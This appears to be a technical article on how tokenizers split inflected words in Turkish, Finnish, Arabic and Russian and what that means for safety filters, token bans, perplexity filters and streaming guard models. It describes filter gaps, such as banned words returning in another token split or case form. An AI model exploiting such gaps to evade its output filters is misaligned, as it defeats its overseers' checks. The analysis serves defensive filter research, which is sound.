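Developers fix the tokenizer's vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens, before they train the model. The tokenizer keeps a word in the vocabulary as one token and splits any other word into several. The model learns an embedding for each token from the contexts where that token occurs. When two word forms share a token, what the model learns from one carries over to the other; otherwise, it can learn the connection only from their similar contexts.

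Three methods produce most vocabularies. All of them count letter sequences in a large corpus, and none needs a dictionary or a grammar.

### Byte-pair encoding on four Finnish forms

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Suppose a corpus has 20 words, all forms of Finnish *katu*, "street": *katu* six times, *katuun* ("into the street") three times, *kadun* ("of the street") seven times and *kadulla* ("on the street") four times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters *a, d, k, l, n, t* and *u*.

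The pair *k* + *a* occurs 20 times, more than any other, so the first merge creates the token *ka*. The program replaces every *k a* with *ka*, counts the pairs again and merges whichever is now most frequent. In this example, if two pairs tie, the program merges the one further to the left.

| Merge | Count | *katu* | *katuun* | *kadun* | *kadulla* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | k a t u | k a t u u n | k a d u n | k a d u l l a |
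| k + a | 20 | ka t u | ka t u u n | ka d u n | ka d u l l a |
| ka + d | 11 | ka t u | ka t u u n | kad u n | kad u l l a |
| kad + u | 11 | ka t u | ka t u u n | kadu n | kadu l l a |
| ka + t | 9 | kat u | kat u u n | kadu n | kadu l l a |
| kat + u | 9 | katu | katu u n | kadu n | kadu l l a |
| kadu + n | 7 | katu | katu u n | kadun | kadu l l a |

After six merges, *katu* and *kadulla* have no token in common, because the *t* of the stem changes to *d*. The last merge also separates *kadun* from *kadulla*, although both contain *kadu*, because *kadun* was frequent enough to become its own token.

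The tokenizer splits a new word by applying the same merges in the same order. *Kadut*, "streets", becomes *kadu* + *t*, which shares a token with *kadulla* but not with *katu* or *kadun*. A real tokenizer is trained on billions of words and would soon merge *lla* too, since many Finnish nouns take that ending. But even with a large vocabulary, related words get different tokens when the stem changes or when a frequent form has its own token.

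### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, the method behind BERT's vocabulary, also merges pairs, but it chooses the pair with the highest score:

score(*ab*) = count(*ab*) / (count(*a*) × count(*b*))

This favours pairs whose parts rarely occur apart. In the toy corpus, *k* occurs 20 times and *a* 24 times, so *k* + *a* scores 20 / (20 × 24), or 0.042. The letter *l* occurs eight times, and *l* + *l* has the highest score, 4 / (8 × 8), or 0.063, so WordPiece would merge *ll* first. BERT's version also splits new words differently, taking the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, then doing the same with the remainder.

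Unigram works in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with a large set of candidate pieces, assigns each a probability, and repeatedly discards those whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. To split a word, it compares complete splits and picks the most probable. If *kadu* has a probability of 0.002, *lla* 0.003, *kad* 0.001 and *ulla* 0.0005 (invented values), multiplying the probabilities in each split makes *kadu* + *lla* twelve times as probable as *kad* + *ulla*. BPE doesn't compare complete splits, and it can't undo an early merge that leads to a bad split of a particular word.

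### Splits of Turkish words

*Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) compares WordPiece tokenizers with seven vocabulary sizes, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, trained on three Turkish corpora of about 5, 20 and 80 gigabytes. Tokenizers with the smallest vocabularies can split even *ev* ("house") into *e* + *v*. Those with 20,000 to 32,000 tokens keep *ev* whole and split *evim* ("my house") into *ev* + *im* and *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") into *ev* + *lerimiz* + *den*.

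The largest vocabularies contain *evim* as a single token and split *evleriniz*, "your houses", into *evlerini* + *z*. WordPiece picks the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, and here that is *evlerini*, itself a Turkish word form. *Ev*, *evim* and *evleriniz* therefore no longer share any token, so a filter that bans particular token sequences would need a separate entry for each.

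Altinok also found that a token boundary fell exactly where the lemma ended in 62% of common inflected nouns but only 18% of common inflected verbs, averaged over vocabularies of 5,000 to 52,000 tokens. More than 95% of common lemmas were single tokens when they stood alone. In a longer list that included rare lemmas, the share was 24% to 58%, depending on the tokenizer. Many slurs are much rarer than a common word like "house", so a tokenizer may well split them even in their dictionary form.

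### Fertility and MorphScore

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The 20 Finnish words above contain 105 letters, so fertility starts at 105 / 20, or 5.25. After six merges, the words take 38 tokens, so fertility falls to 1.9.

Comparing fertility across languages can mislead, because English uses separate words for much of what Turkish or Finnish expresses in one word. The table shows the fertility of an ideal tokenizer that splits each phrase exactly at morpheme boundaries.

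| English phrase | Fertility | Equivalent | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| from our books | 1.3 | Turkish *kitaplarımızdan* | 4 |
| on our street, too | 1 | Finnish *kadullammekin* | 4 |
| and with their book | 1 | Arabic *wa-bi-kitābihim* | 4 |
| to friends | 1.5 | Russian *druz'yam* | 2 |

The Turkish, Finnish and Arabic words take as many tokens as their English translations, and the Russian word takes one fewer. High fertility therefore isn't a sign of damage by itself. Comparing the number of tokens needed for the same text is fairer, and that number also determines how much computation is required. On the largest corpus, Altinok's models took 74 hours to train with the smallest vocabulary and 34 hours with the largest.

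MorphScore measures whether tokens end where morphemes end. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes the calculation, which compares the positions of token and morpheme boundaries in a word to compute precision and recall. *Kitaplarımızdan* has morpheme boundaries after the 5th, 8th and 12th letters. If a tokenizer produces *kitap* + *ları* + *mızdan*, its boundaries come after the 5th and 9th. One of these two boundaries is correct, so precision is 50%. The tokenizer finds one of the three morpheme boundaries, so recall is 33%, and F1 is 0.40.

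Splitting the word into single letters would produce 14 boundaries, including all three true ones, for an F1 of 0.35, which is nearly as good. The calculation also leaves out every word that the tokenizer keeps whole, so storing many inflected forms in the vocabulary doesn't lower the score. For Turkish, *Morpheus* reports an average F1 of 0.35 to 0.44 for the usual subword tokenizers and 0.61 for its own tokenizer, which learns to predict morpheme boundaries.

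### How fragmentation could weaken a classifier

Suppose a classifier's training examples contain three forms of a harmful word, and a new message contains a fourth. A stem token shared with the other forms gives the classifier some evidence that the new one is harmful. Without that token, the classifier may treat the word as unfamiliar and miss the message.

This hypothesis combines two possible problems. A small vocabulary splits a word into so many pieces that none of them means much, while a large one can give each inflected form its own token. Enlarging the vocabulary reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

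Either problem might disappear if the model has read enough text to learn how word forms are related. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) tested models' knowledge of these relationships in Turkish and Finnish. In the productivity task, a model received a root and a set of suffixes, possibly out of order, and had to build the correct word. For example, *ev*, *-den*, *-ler* and *-imiz* would become *evlerimizden*. In the systematicity task, the model had to judge whether a combination was valid, and the strictest score gave credit only if it judged every combination of the same pieces correctly. The researchers ran both tasks with real roots and with invented ones, for which they supplied the real root as a definition.

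GPT-4 did best of the four models tested, but it scored well below native speakers.

| GPT-4's gap to native speakers, in percentage points | Real roots | Invented roots |
|---|---|---|
| Building Turkish words | 43 | 51 |
| Building Finnish words | 41 | 49 |
| Judging Turkish words, strict score | 19 | 47 |
| Judging Finnish words, strict score | 9 | 25 |

GPT-4's accuracy at building the longest Turkish words fell almost to zero. The gap between GPT-4 and humans was much smaller when judging words with real roots, a task closer to what a filter does. It widened for invented roots, which resemble newly coined slang. The human scores come from two native speakers per language, who answered 60 or 70 items.

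All four models are now several generations old, but Reda and colleagues' 2026 test in Arabic suggests that the weakness has not disappeared. Neither test isolates the tokenizer's effect, because the models also differ in size and training data.

### Five tokenizers on Turkish hate speech

A direct test would train the same classifier several times on the same labelled texts, changing only the tokenizer. Toraman, Yilmaz and colleagues (2022) did nearly that for Turkish in *Impact of Tokenization on Language Models*. They trained five medium-sized language models from scratch, each with a different tokenizer, and then trained each further on six tasks. One task was to label tweets as hateful, offensive or normal, using 100,000 tweets about subjects such as religion, gender and politics.

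Four of the five tokenizers had vocabularies of about 16,600 tokens, and the fifth used single bytes. The morphological tokenizer split words with Zemberek. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels, weighted by the number of examples per label. The second column shows how each tokenizer split *toplumsal barış sağlanır*, "social peace would be achieved".

| Tokenizer | Example | Unknown tokens in the tweets | Hate-speech F1 | Sentiment F1 |
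|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | *toplumsal, barış, sağlan + ır* | almost none | 0.745 | 0.884 |
| BPE | *toplumsal, barış, sağ + lanır* | none | 0.738 | 0.881 |
| Morphological | *toplum + sal, barış, sağ + lanır* | 17% | 0.726 | 0.823 |
| Whole words | unknown, *barış*, unknown | 52% | 0.648 | 0.805 |
| Bytes | single letters | – | 0.607 | 0.812 |

The morphological tokenizer finished slightly behind both WordPiece and BPE, so shared stems may not be what a hate-speech classifier most needs. One reason it finished behind is that it never splits a stem, so any stem missing from its vocabulary becomes an unknown token. Only 1–2% of tokens were unknown in the news articles and other more formal texts, but 17–18% were unknown in tweets and film reviews, where people use slang and misspell words. Zemberek also made mistakes, such as leaving *İstanbullular* ("people of Istanbul") whole. The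 experiment therefore tests a morphological tokenizer with realistic errors, and a perfect one might do better.

The word-level model lost over half the tokens in the tweets, yet its F1 was only about 0.10 below the best. Presumably many hateful tweets contain several clues, or a common word that was in the vocabulary. BERTurk, a larger Turkish model with more training and about 2.6 times as many parameters, reached an F1 of 0.781. Its lead over the best medium-sized model was about twice the gap between WordPiece and the morphological tokenizer.

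The study's main weakness as a test of filters is that weighted F1 combines all three labels, so it does not show how many hateful tweets each model missed. Toraman and colleagues also did not compare tweets containing dictionary forms with tweets containing rarer inflected forms, where a shared stem would matter most.

### Vocabulary size and sentiment

Altinok's study includes a sentiment test, which is similar to a hate-speech task, but no hate-speech task itself. The models all trained on the same 80-gigabyte corpus but used different tokenizers. The ranges below cover the three corpora used to build those tokenizers.

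| Vocabulary | Fertility | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.3–6.6 | 78.8–83.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.6–3.9 | 80.1–84.6% |
| 20,000 | 2.0–2.3 | 83.0–84.9% |
| 32,000 | 1.5–1.7 | 84.5–84.7% |
| 52,000 | 1.3–1.4 | 85.0–85.7% |
| 128,000 | 1.14–1.18 | 84.7–85.8% |

Accuracy rose by two to six points as the number of tokens per word fell from more than six to just over one. This weakly supports the idea that splitting words into too many pieces does harm. It also counts against the idea that a classifier needs shared stems, because the largest vocabularies store the most whole inflected forms and did about as well as any. Altinok recommends vocabularies of 20,000 to 32,000 tokens for sentiment in part of the discussion, but the highest scores are at 52,000 and 128,000. On a separate list of test words, some of the 128,000-token vocabularies split nearly every word into letters, which is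 hard to reconcile with the tokens-per-word figures in the table. Differences of a point or less should not count for much.

For the simpler neural networks in the same study, the effect of splitting words depended heavily on the task. On sentiment, a network given whole words reached about 85%, and one given letters reached 84.3%. On labelling parts of speech, where the endings carry much of the information, the scores were about 60 for whole words and 91.6 for letters. The difference was between these two for recognising names, with F1 of about 0.5 for whole words, 0.70 for letters and 0.75 for morphemes.

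Sentiment depends heavily on a few common words, such as those for "awful" and "wonderful", whose frequent forms any tokenizer handles well. The same is probably true of common insults. A rare slur is more like a name, so tokenization may matter more for words that seldom appear in a safety classifier's training data.

### BPE against Unigram

Vemula and colleagues found much larger differences between tokenizers in Telugu, an agglutinative language of southern India. They trained 72 small BERT-style models in Telugu, Hindi and English. Some tokenizers worked on ordinary text, and others on text already split by a morphological analyser or by Morfessor, a program that infers morpheme-like pieces from raw text. These are the average Telugu scores across all tasks with the largest vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens.

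| Tokenizer | Ordinary text | Split by Morfessor first | Split by an analyser first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 77.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Whole words | 70.4 | 70.2 | 67.8 |
| BPE | 65.8 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Letters | 65.7 | – | – |

Switching from BPE to Unigram added 11.5 points on average and 13 points on text classification, the kind of task closest to filtering. Splitting words at likely morphemes before tokenizing added at most 1.5 points to BPE in this table and lowered Unigram's score. Tokenizers that aligned better with morphemes, as measured by MorphScore F1, tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.47, p = 0.047). But once Vemula and colleagues accounted for the choice of BPE or Unigram, better alignment predicted higher scores only on grammatical tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and parsing.

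Unigram's lead in Telugu may well be smaller elsewhere. In Telugu, BPE did no better than single letters and worse than whole words, but in Toraman and colleagues' Turkish experiment it easily beat both. The Telugu models were also tiny, with 8.5 million parameters outside the embeddings, and Telugu has its own script.

### Predicting performance from tokenizer measures

A developer could choose a tokenizer for Turkish without training a model first if fertility or MorphScore reliably predicted model performance. *Doğal Dil İşlemede Tokenizasyon Standartları ve Ölçümü* (Bayram, Fincan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures for this purpose and compared them with models' scores on 6,200 Turkish exam questions. The share of Turkish tokens in a tokenizer's output tracked the scores better than "purity", which measures how well tokens preserve linguistic units.

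A much larger study found that such correlations seldom hold up elsewhere. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 measures, including fertility and MorphScore, across 159 models and nine languages. Of the four languages discussed here, it included only Turkish. The models came from three groups, including Altıntaş and colleagues' 14 TokSuite models.

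Changing the tokenizer did change performance. The best and worst TokSuite models differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points on average, depending on the language, and by 46 points on one benchmark. But no measure consistently predicted which tokenizer would do better. Nineteen of the 29 measures had a statistically significant correlation with performance, but the strongest was 0.27. Once the researchers accounted for model size, no measure explained more than an additional 1.5% of the variation. Nearly all the measures correlated moderately with performance on at least one task and moderately but negatively on another.

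In one of the three groups, Lopardo and colleagues varied the tokenization algorithm (BPE or Unigram) and the vocabulary size in English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese. Average performance differed by 1.7 to 3.8 points among models of the same size, far less than the Telugu gap. Amharic builds words from consonant roots much as Arabic does, so rich morphology alone doesn't produce a large difference. The study used general benchmarks rather than safety tests, and some of its smaller models scored near chance.

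### Refusals in ten languages

Safety data give little support to the fragmentation hypothesis either. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 potentially harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each. They then estimated how much each language and each prompt contributed to unsafe answers, with this model:

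P(safe) = σ(*α*ᵢ [(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼL) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*L + *τ*ᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term *θ* is the general safety of model *j*, and *δ* adjusts it for language *L*. The term *β* is the difficulty of prompt *i* in English, and *γ* is the general difficulty of the language. The weight *α* reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The term *τ*, called the cross-lingual safety gap, is the extra difficulty of that particular prompt in that particular language.

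Prompts that needed many more tokens than their English versions did not have larger gaps, although larger gaps would be expected if long token sequences made harmful requests harder to recognise. The correlation between the token-length ratio and *τ* was +0.011 (p = 0.55), and it was not significant in seven of the nine languages other than English.

This is good evidence against an effect that varies from prompt to prompt. It is weaker evidence against an effect on a whole language, because *γ* or *δ* would absorb any penalty that applied equally to every Arabic prompt. The researchers also measured all lengths with Tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer, although they tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models too, which may split the same text differently.

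In 22 of the 61 configurations, the share of unsafe answers was highest in English. Sixteen of these were Grok models, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude. Each configuration is a model with one of four sampling settings, so the 22 represent only a handful of models. Still, this result is hard to explain if inflection or fragmentation is the main source of unsafe answers.

Javanese had the largest share of prompts that were harder than in English (44%), followed by Swahili (34%). The other seven languages, including the morphologically rich Arabic and Korean, ranged from 17% to 27%. Javanese inflects its words much less than Korean does but has far less text online, so this pattern is more consistent with scarce data than with rich morphology.

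These results concern chat models' refusals, and Arabic is the only one of the four main languages in the test. Refusal rates cannot be used to estimate a filter's miss rate, because misunderstanding affects the two systems differently. A chat model that misunderstands a harmful request usually can't fulfil it, so its answer counts as safe, while a filter that misunderstands the same request lets it through. Zhang and colleagues found misunderstanding in 4% of the Grok models' Javanese answers and about 0.6% of their English ones, which was too few to explain why Grok did worst in English.

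### Morphology-aware and byte-level models

Some developers have built tokenizers that try to follow morpheme boundaries. Altinok cites a 2023 study by Erkaya and Güngör whose tokenizer kept Turkish suffixes whole and produced small but consistent gains over WordPiece on several tasks, including sentiment. *Morpheus* found the exact boundary of 70% of rare roots, while the other tokenizers that reproduce their input exactly found at most 45%. This could help filters recognize uncommon insults, though the paper does not test harmful text.

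*Morpheus* splits words at better boundaries but produces 30% more tokens than byte-level BPE on the same text. With the same computing budget, a small language model trained on its tokens also predicted text slightly less well (1.451 bits per character against 1.411).

Byte-level models need no learned vocabulary. They read the bytes in which computers store text, one at a time. Each byte has one of 256 values, so no word is unknown, and *katu* and *kadulla* always share their first two units. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Russian or Arabic letter takes two.

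| English phrase | Bytes | Equivalent | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| from our books | 14 | Turkish *kitaplarımızdan* | 17 |
| on our street, too | 18 | Finnish *kadullammekin* | 13 |
| and with their book | 19 | Arabic وبكتابهم | 16 |
| to friends | 10 | Russian друзьям | 14 |

The Russian and Arabic words would take 7 and 8 bytes if each letter took one byte, so their extra length comes from the encoding rather than the grammar.

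Byte sequences are several times as long as subword sequences. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares every position with many others, so four times as many positions require about sixteen times as many comparisons. Less text also fits within a fixed input limit. The Byte Latent Transformer reduces the computation by grouping bytes into longer units, with boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict. A compromise that needs less computation is to represent a word by its short letter sequences, as the word-embedding method fastText does.

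The evidence on whether splitting text into letters or bytes helps with inflected languages is mixed. The byte-based model came last on Turkish hate speech, and Toraman and colleagues suggest that their medium-sized models were too small to learn how letters combine. In Telugu, single letters did as well as BPE but far worse than Unigram. Altinok's letter-based network almost matched BERTurk at labelling Turkish parts of speech (91.6 against 92.6) without any pretraining. It was much worse at judging whether two sentences mean similar things. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings, compared with 0.45 for a network that received morphemes. The letter-based network also had a different design and no pretrained word embeddings, so the units may not explain the whole difference.

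## Filters that act on single tokens

A list of banned tokens blocks only the sequences it contains, so any difference in how the tokenizer splits a word can affect whether the list blocks it. A classifier, by contrast, can learn that *katu* and *kadulla* are forms of the same word even if they share no token.

### Banning tokens during generation

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A developer can first add a bias *b* to any score:

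P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

A bias of −2 divides a token's odds by about 7.4, and a bias of minus infinity bans the token. To ban a word made of several tokens, the software bans the last token once the model has produced the ones before it.

Tokenizers usually give *book*, *Book* and *BOOK* different tokens. Many also attach the space before a word to its first token, so *book* after a space differs from *book* after a quotation mark. A filter therefore needs six entries for every form of a word, to cover three capitalisations with and without the space.

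| Noun | Forms | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| English *book* | 2 | 12 |
| Turkish *kitap*, "book" | 108 | 648 |
| Finnish *auto*, "car" | 193 | 1,158 |

The Turkish count comes from UniMorph's slots, some of which share a spelling, and the Finnish count comes from the forms Nikolaev and Bermel found in online discussions.

The list can be shorter in practice, because banning a sequence also blocks every longer word that begins with it, as prefix matching does. If a tokenizer splits *kitaplarımızdan* into *kitap* + *ları* + *mızdan*, banning *kitap* blocks the whole word. *Kitabı* still needs its own entry, as does any frequent form that the tokenizer stores whole. For the four forms of *katu* in the BPE example, the entries *katu*, *kadun* and *kadu* are enough after six merges. After one merge, a single entry for *ka* would block all four forms, along with unrelated words such as *kala*, "fish".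 The developer may never notice that a token ban has blocked an innocent word, because the model writes something else, whereas a blocklist records a flag for each match.

Banning tokens in the middle of a word causes further problems. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes a test that bans a model's preferred tokens to see whether it can still answer in other words. It bans tokens only at the start of words, because mid-word bans push models into invalid bytes or repeated fragments. But a ban on a multi-token word takes effect on the last token, after the model has already written the beginning, and the most likely replacement may be another ending of the same word.

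The model can also spell the same word with different tokens. A word of *L* letters can be split in 2^(*L*−1) ways: 16 for *kitap* and 16,384 for *kitaplarımızdan*. A filter entry usually covers only the tokenizer's standard split. Most of the others are improbable, but the model can produce any split whose pieces are all in its vocabulary. Checking letters instead of tokens would catch every split, but that amounts to running an ordinary blocklist at every step of generation.

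Lowering a token's probability is gentler than banning it, but word fragments are poor targets for this too. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) calculated which tokens to suppress to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. Of the 5,602 suppressed tokens, 1,525 were fragments. Their average score was −0.12, compared with −0.73 for tokens that introduce wordy reasoning, probably because a fragment occurs in many unrelated words.

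### MinTox and ReSeTOX

In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023), Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues tested token bans in far more languages than anyone had before. Their system, MinTox, translates a sentence and searches the result with ETOX and the Toxicity-200 lists. If it finds a listed word in the translation but none in the source, it bans that word's tokens, including alternative capitalisations, and translates the sentence again.

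*ReSeTOX* leaves every token available. When a listed word appears, it adjusts the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. It corrects the stored attention values once, to make toxic continuations less probable while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. The model then chooses the next word again using the corrected values.

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the two methods on the same translation model. The scores are averages over as many as 164 output languages.

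| Measure | No filter | ReSeTOX | MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detected, HolisticBias | 0.407% | 0.232% | 0.030% |
| Toxicity detected, FLORES-200 | 0.592% | 0.585% | 0.033% |
| Translation quality, FLORES-200 (BLEU, out of 100) | 17.96 | 16.59 | 17.29 |

MinTox removed 93% of the detected toxicity on HolisticBias, and ReSeTOX removed 43%. On FLORES-200, MinTox probably removed mainly harmless words, because most flags on that formal text in the earlier human evaluation were harmless uses of ambiguous words.

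ETOX also measured the outcome, so a toxic form missing from its list counts as a success. In a Russian example from Costa-jussà and colleagues, MinTox banned an insult in the nominative case, and the new translation contained the same insult in the instrumental, much as a ban on *drug* ("friend") might produce *drugom* ("with a friend"). ETOX detected nothing in the new translation because the instrumental form was not on its list. This is one hand-picked example, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

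In translations out of English, a word that MinTox had banned came back in a different token split in 6.4% of cases on one test set and 9.4% on HolisticBias. The Catalan word *porqueria*, "filth", is typical. MinTox banned *por* + *quer* + *ia*, and the model wrote *por* + *qu* + *eria*.

Results for individual languages appear mostly as charts of ETOX detections. Native speakers checked flagged output from a speech translation system, but only in Catalan and Spanish. MinTox reduced the confirmed toxic sentences from 231 to 21 in Catalan and from 826 to 59 in Spanish. *Porqueria* accounted for 18 of the 21 remaining in Catalan. In Spanish, the annotators also found 17 toxic sentences that ETOX had missed after the second translation. Neither language has noun cases, so we can learn little about Finnish or Turkish from these checks. Banning the entire word list instead of only the detected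 word roughly halved the remaining toxicity in translations out of English, but lowered BLEU by about one point.

*ReSeTOX* gives figures for each language. For some languages, it also reports scores from Detoxify, a trained classifier that does not depend on the word lists.

| Output language | ETOX detections before | After | Reduction | Fall in Detoxify score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 981 | 314 | 68% | 60% |
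| French | 418 | 106 | 75% | 63% |
| Turkish | 299 | 67 | 78% | 46% |
| Russian | 151 | 60 | 60% | 51% |
| Standard Arabic | 252 | 145 | 42% | – |
| Finnish | 1,935 | 1,348 | 30% | – |
| Basque | 4,377 | 745 | 83% | – |

The reductions were small in Finnish and large in Basque, so morphology does not predict them. In Turkish, detections fell much more than the Detoxify score did. That gap could arise because the list lacks some forms of toxic words or because it lacks some toxic words altogether. A classifier's score also need not fall in proportion to the number of toxic words.

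### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity rises as a language model gives the tokens lower probabilities. Four successive tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, for example, have a perplexity of 6.3. Developers use the filter to catch the garbled strings that some attack programs generate, not harmful requests in normal language. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set its threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests in English, so all of those passed. The filter caught every machine-generated attack in the test, whether it scored the whole prompt or ten tokens at a time.

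The filter cannot distinguish garbled text from normal text that the model predicts poorly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false positives for this reason. Text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data may cause them too. *ReSeTOX* used a small multilingual model, BLOOM, to measure the perplexity of its unfiltered translations, which was 106 for French, 147 for Spanish, 234 for Portuguese, 385 for Arabic and 581 for Indonesian. A hypothetical threshold of 300 would be nearly three times the French figure but below the Arabic and Indonesian ones. These were machine translations selected because they contained toxic words, so ordinary text would score differently. Indonesian had the highest perplexity despite having much less inflection than Arabic, which suggests that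 rich morphology is not the main reason for the differences.

Splitting a word into more tokens can lower its perplexity, because the formula averages over tokens. Suppose a model gives an inflected word a total probability of 1 in 10,000. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 10,000. If the tokenizer splits it into four tokens and the total probability stays the same, the perplexity is 10. A language whose words are split into many tokens can therefore look easier to predict than English. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used perplexity to compare the fluency of the same test sentences in several languages. On one data set, Hindi scored as the most fluent and English as the least, so an English threshold will not always be too strict for other languages. Averaging over letters instead of tokens would remove the effect of token splitting, but not the effect of scarce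 training data.

A separate threshold for each language would deal with both. The developer could score a large sample of harmless Finnish text and choose the value that only 1% of it exceeds. This requires no labelled harmful examples, but it does require identifying each prompt's language. Developers who filter training data already do something similar. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used perplexity to discard badly scanned documents, calculating it with existing small models for 48 languages, each trained on that language's Wikipedia. Even so, the team chose the threshold for each collection by hand, 2,310 for one and 1,500 for another.

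No one appears to have published the false-positive rate of a perplexity filter on ordinary Finnish, Turkish, Russian or Arabic prompts. The nearest evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, some of which also rely on how predictable the text is. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested several in 18 languages and found that the competing methods largely failed outside English, especially in Arabic, Cyrillic and Greek script and in Czech and Polish. Its own method had an average false-positive rate of about 0% and missed 8.7% of machine-written texts. That method shuffles each text and measures how the perplexity changes, so a language's generally high perplexity should affect the result less.

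### Guard models that score text as it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A streaming guard scores each token as it appears so that the software can stop the answer early. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags an answer only after two consecutive tokens are labelled controversial or unsafe.

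Such a guard has less information partway through a Turkish sentence than partway through an English one. *Kitabı okudum* means "I read the book", and *kitabı okumadım* means "I did not read the book". The object comes first, then the stem *oku-*, then the negative suffix *-ma-*, whereas English puts "did not" before "read". Finnish (*en lukenut*), Russian (*ne chital*) and Arabic (*lam aqra'*) also place the negative word before the verb, so rich morphology does not by itself delay negation. But other suffixes can still reverse a meaning late, such as the Finnish *-tta* in *valotta*, "without light".

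The tokenizer affects how soon the guard can detect negation. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test of words that depend on negation, such as English *ever*, compares *duymadı*, "did not hear", with *duymayı*, "hearing" as the object of a sentence. One model's tokenizer begins both with the token *duyma*, which leaves the negation uncertain. Another model's tokenizer splits after *duy*, so the next token shows whether the verb is negated. The first model scored 62.7 in Turkish. The second scored 75.5, despite having less Turkish training data. The models also differ in other ways, and *BLiMPPI* presents the tokenizer's effect on the scores only as a hypothesis.

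In the meantime, the guard's behaviour depends on its training. Zhao and colleagues had several models continue each unfinished answer. They labelled a token as the start of harm only if at least 85% of the continuations were judged unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text unsafe as it stood. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, instead trained their guard to predict the average harm score of the continuations. Suppose a Turkish answer has reached a verb stem, and 10 of 16 continuations are harmful while the other six negate the verb. Zhao and colleagues' rule labels the text safe for now, whereas Kavumba and colleagues' guard is trained to predict 0.63.

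Using the worst continuation instead of the average raised the share of harmful answers caught on time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8%. The same trade-off would presumably apply to Turkish verbs, but Kavumba and colleagues report no results by language.

Waiting a little longer avoids much of the problem. *SentGuard* (2026) scores an answer at the end of each sentence, when the suffix has arrived. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) can score every few tokens instead of every one. It also reads the chatbot's internal state, which the chatbot uses to predict its next token, so such a guard might have some information about a suffix before it appears, though *PGuard* does not test this.

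Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of their guard in several languages, a streaming one and one that receives the complete answer. The table shows how many F1 points lower the streaming version scored at three model sizes, with controversial answers counted as unsafe.

| Language | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.4 (streaming was better) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
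| Russian | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The results do not include separate scores for Turkish or Finnish. Japanese and Korean are the closest substitutes, since both put the verb last and often mark negation after its stem. Their scores dropped the most in the smallest and largest models, but not in the middle one. Late suffixes are probably not the main cause, because the largest streaming model also scored lower than the other version on users' prompts, which both versions receive in full. It lost 7.4 points in Japanese and 3.1 in Korean, but none in English. Nobody seems to have compared a streaming guard's scores on matched Turkish sentences with and without the negative suffix.

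Scarce labels are a better-documented problem. Training a streaming guard requires examples that mark where an answer becomes harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) had such labels only in English. In other languages, it labeled a harmful answer unsafe from the first token, even if it opened innocently. The resulting multilingual guard wrongly flags safe text more often than it misses harmful text, while the English guard does the reverse.

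## Character n-grams, word vectors and sentence embeddings

Token bans, like blocklists, need an exact match. Other filters score how closely a new word or text resembles known harmful ones, so even a word form missing from their examples can raise the score. They compare spellings, the contexts words appear in, or the meaning of whole sentences.

### Shared letter sequences

A character n-gram is a sequence of *n* neighbouring characters. Software usually adds a mark at the start and end of each word. With *n* = 3 and a dot as the mark, *kitap* has five n-grams: ·ki, kit, ita, tap and ap·. *Kitaplarımızdan* has 15, including the first four of these. In Arabic script, *kitāb* (كتاب) has four and *kutub* (كتب) has three. They share only the first, which consists of the start mark and the letters for *k* and *t*.

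| Listed word | Other word | N-grams of the listed word that recur |
|---|---|---|
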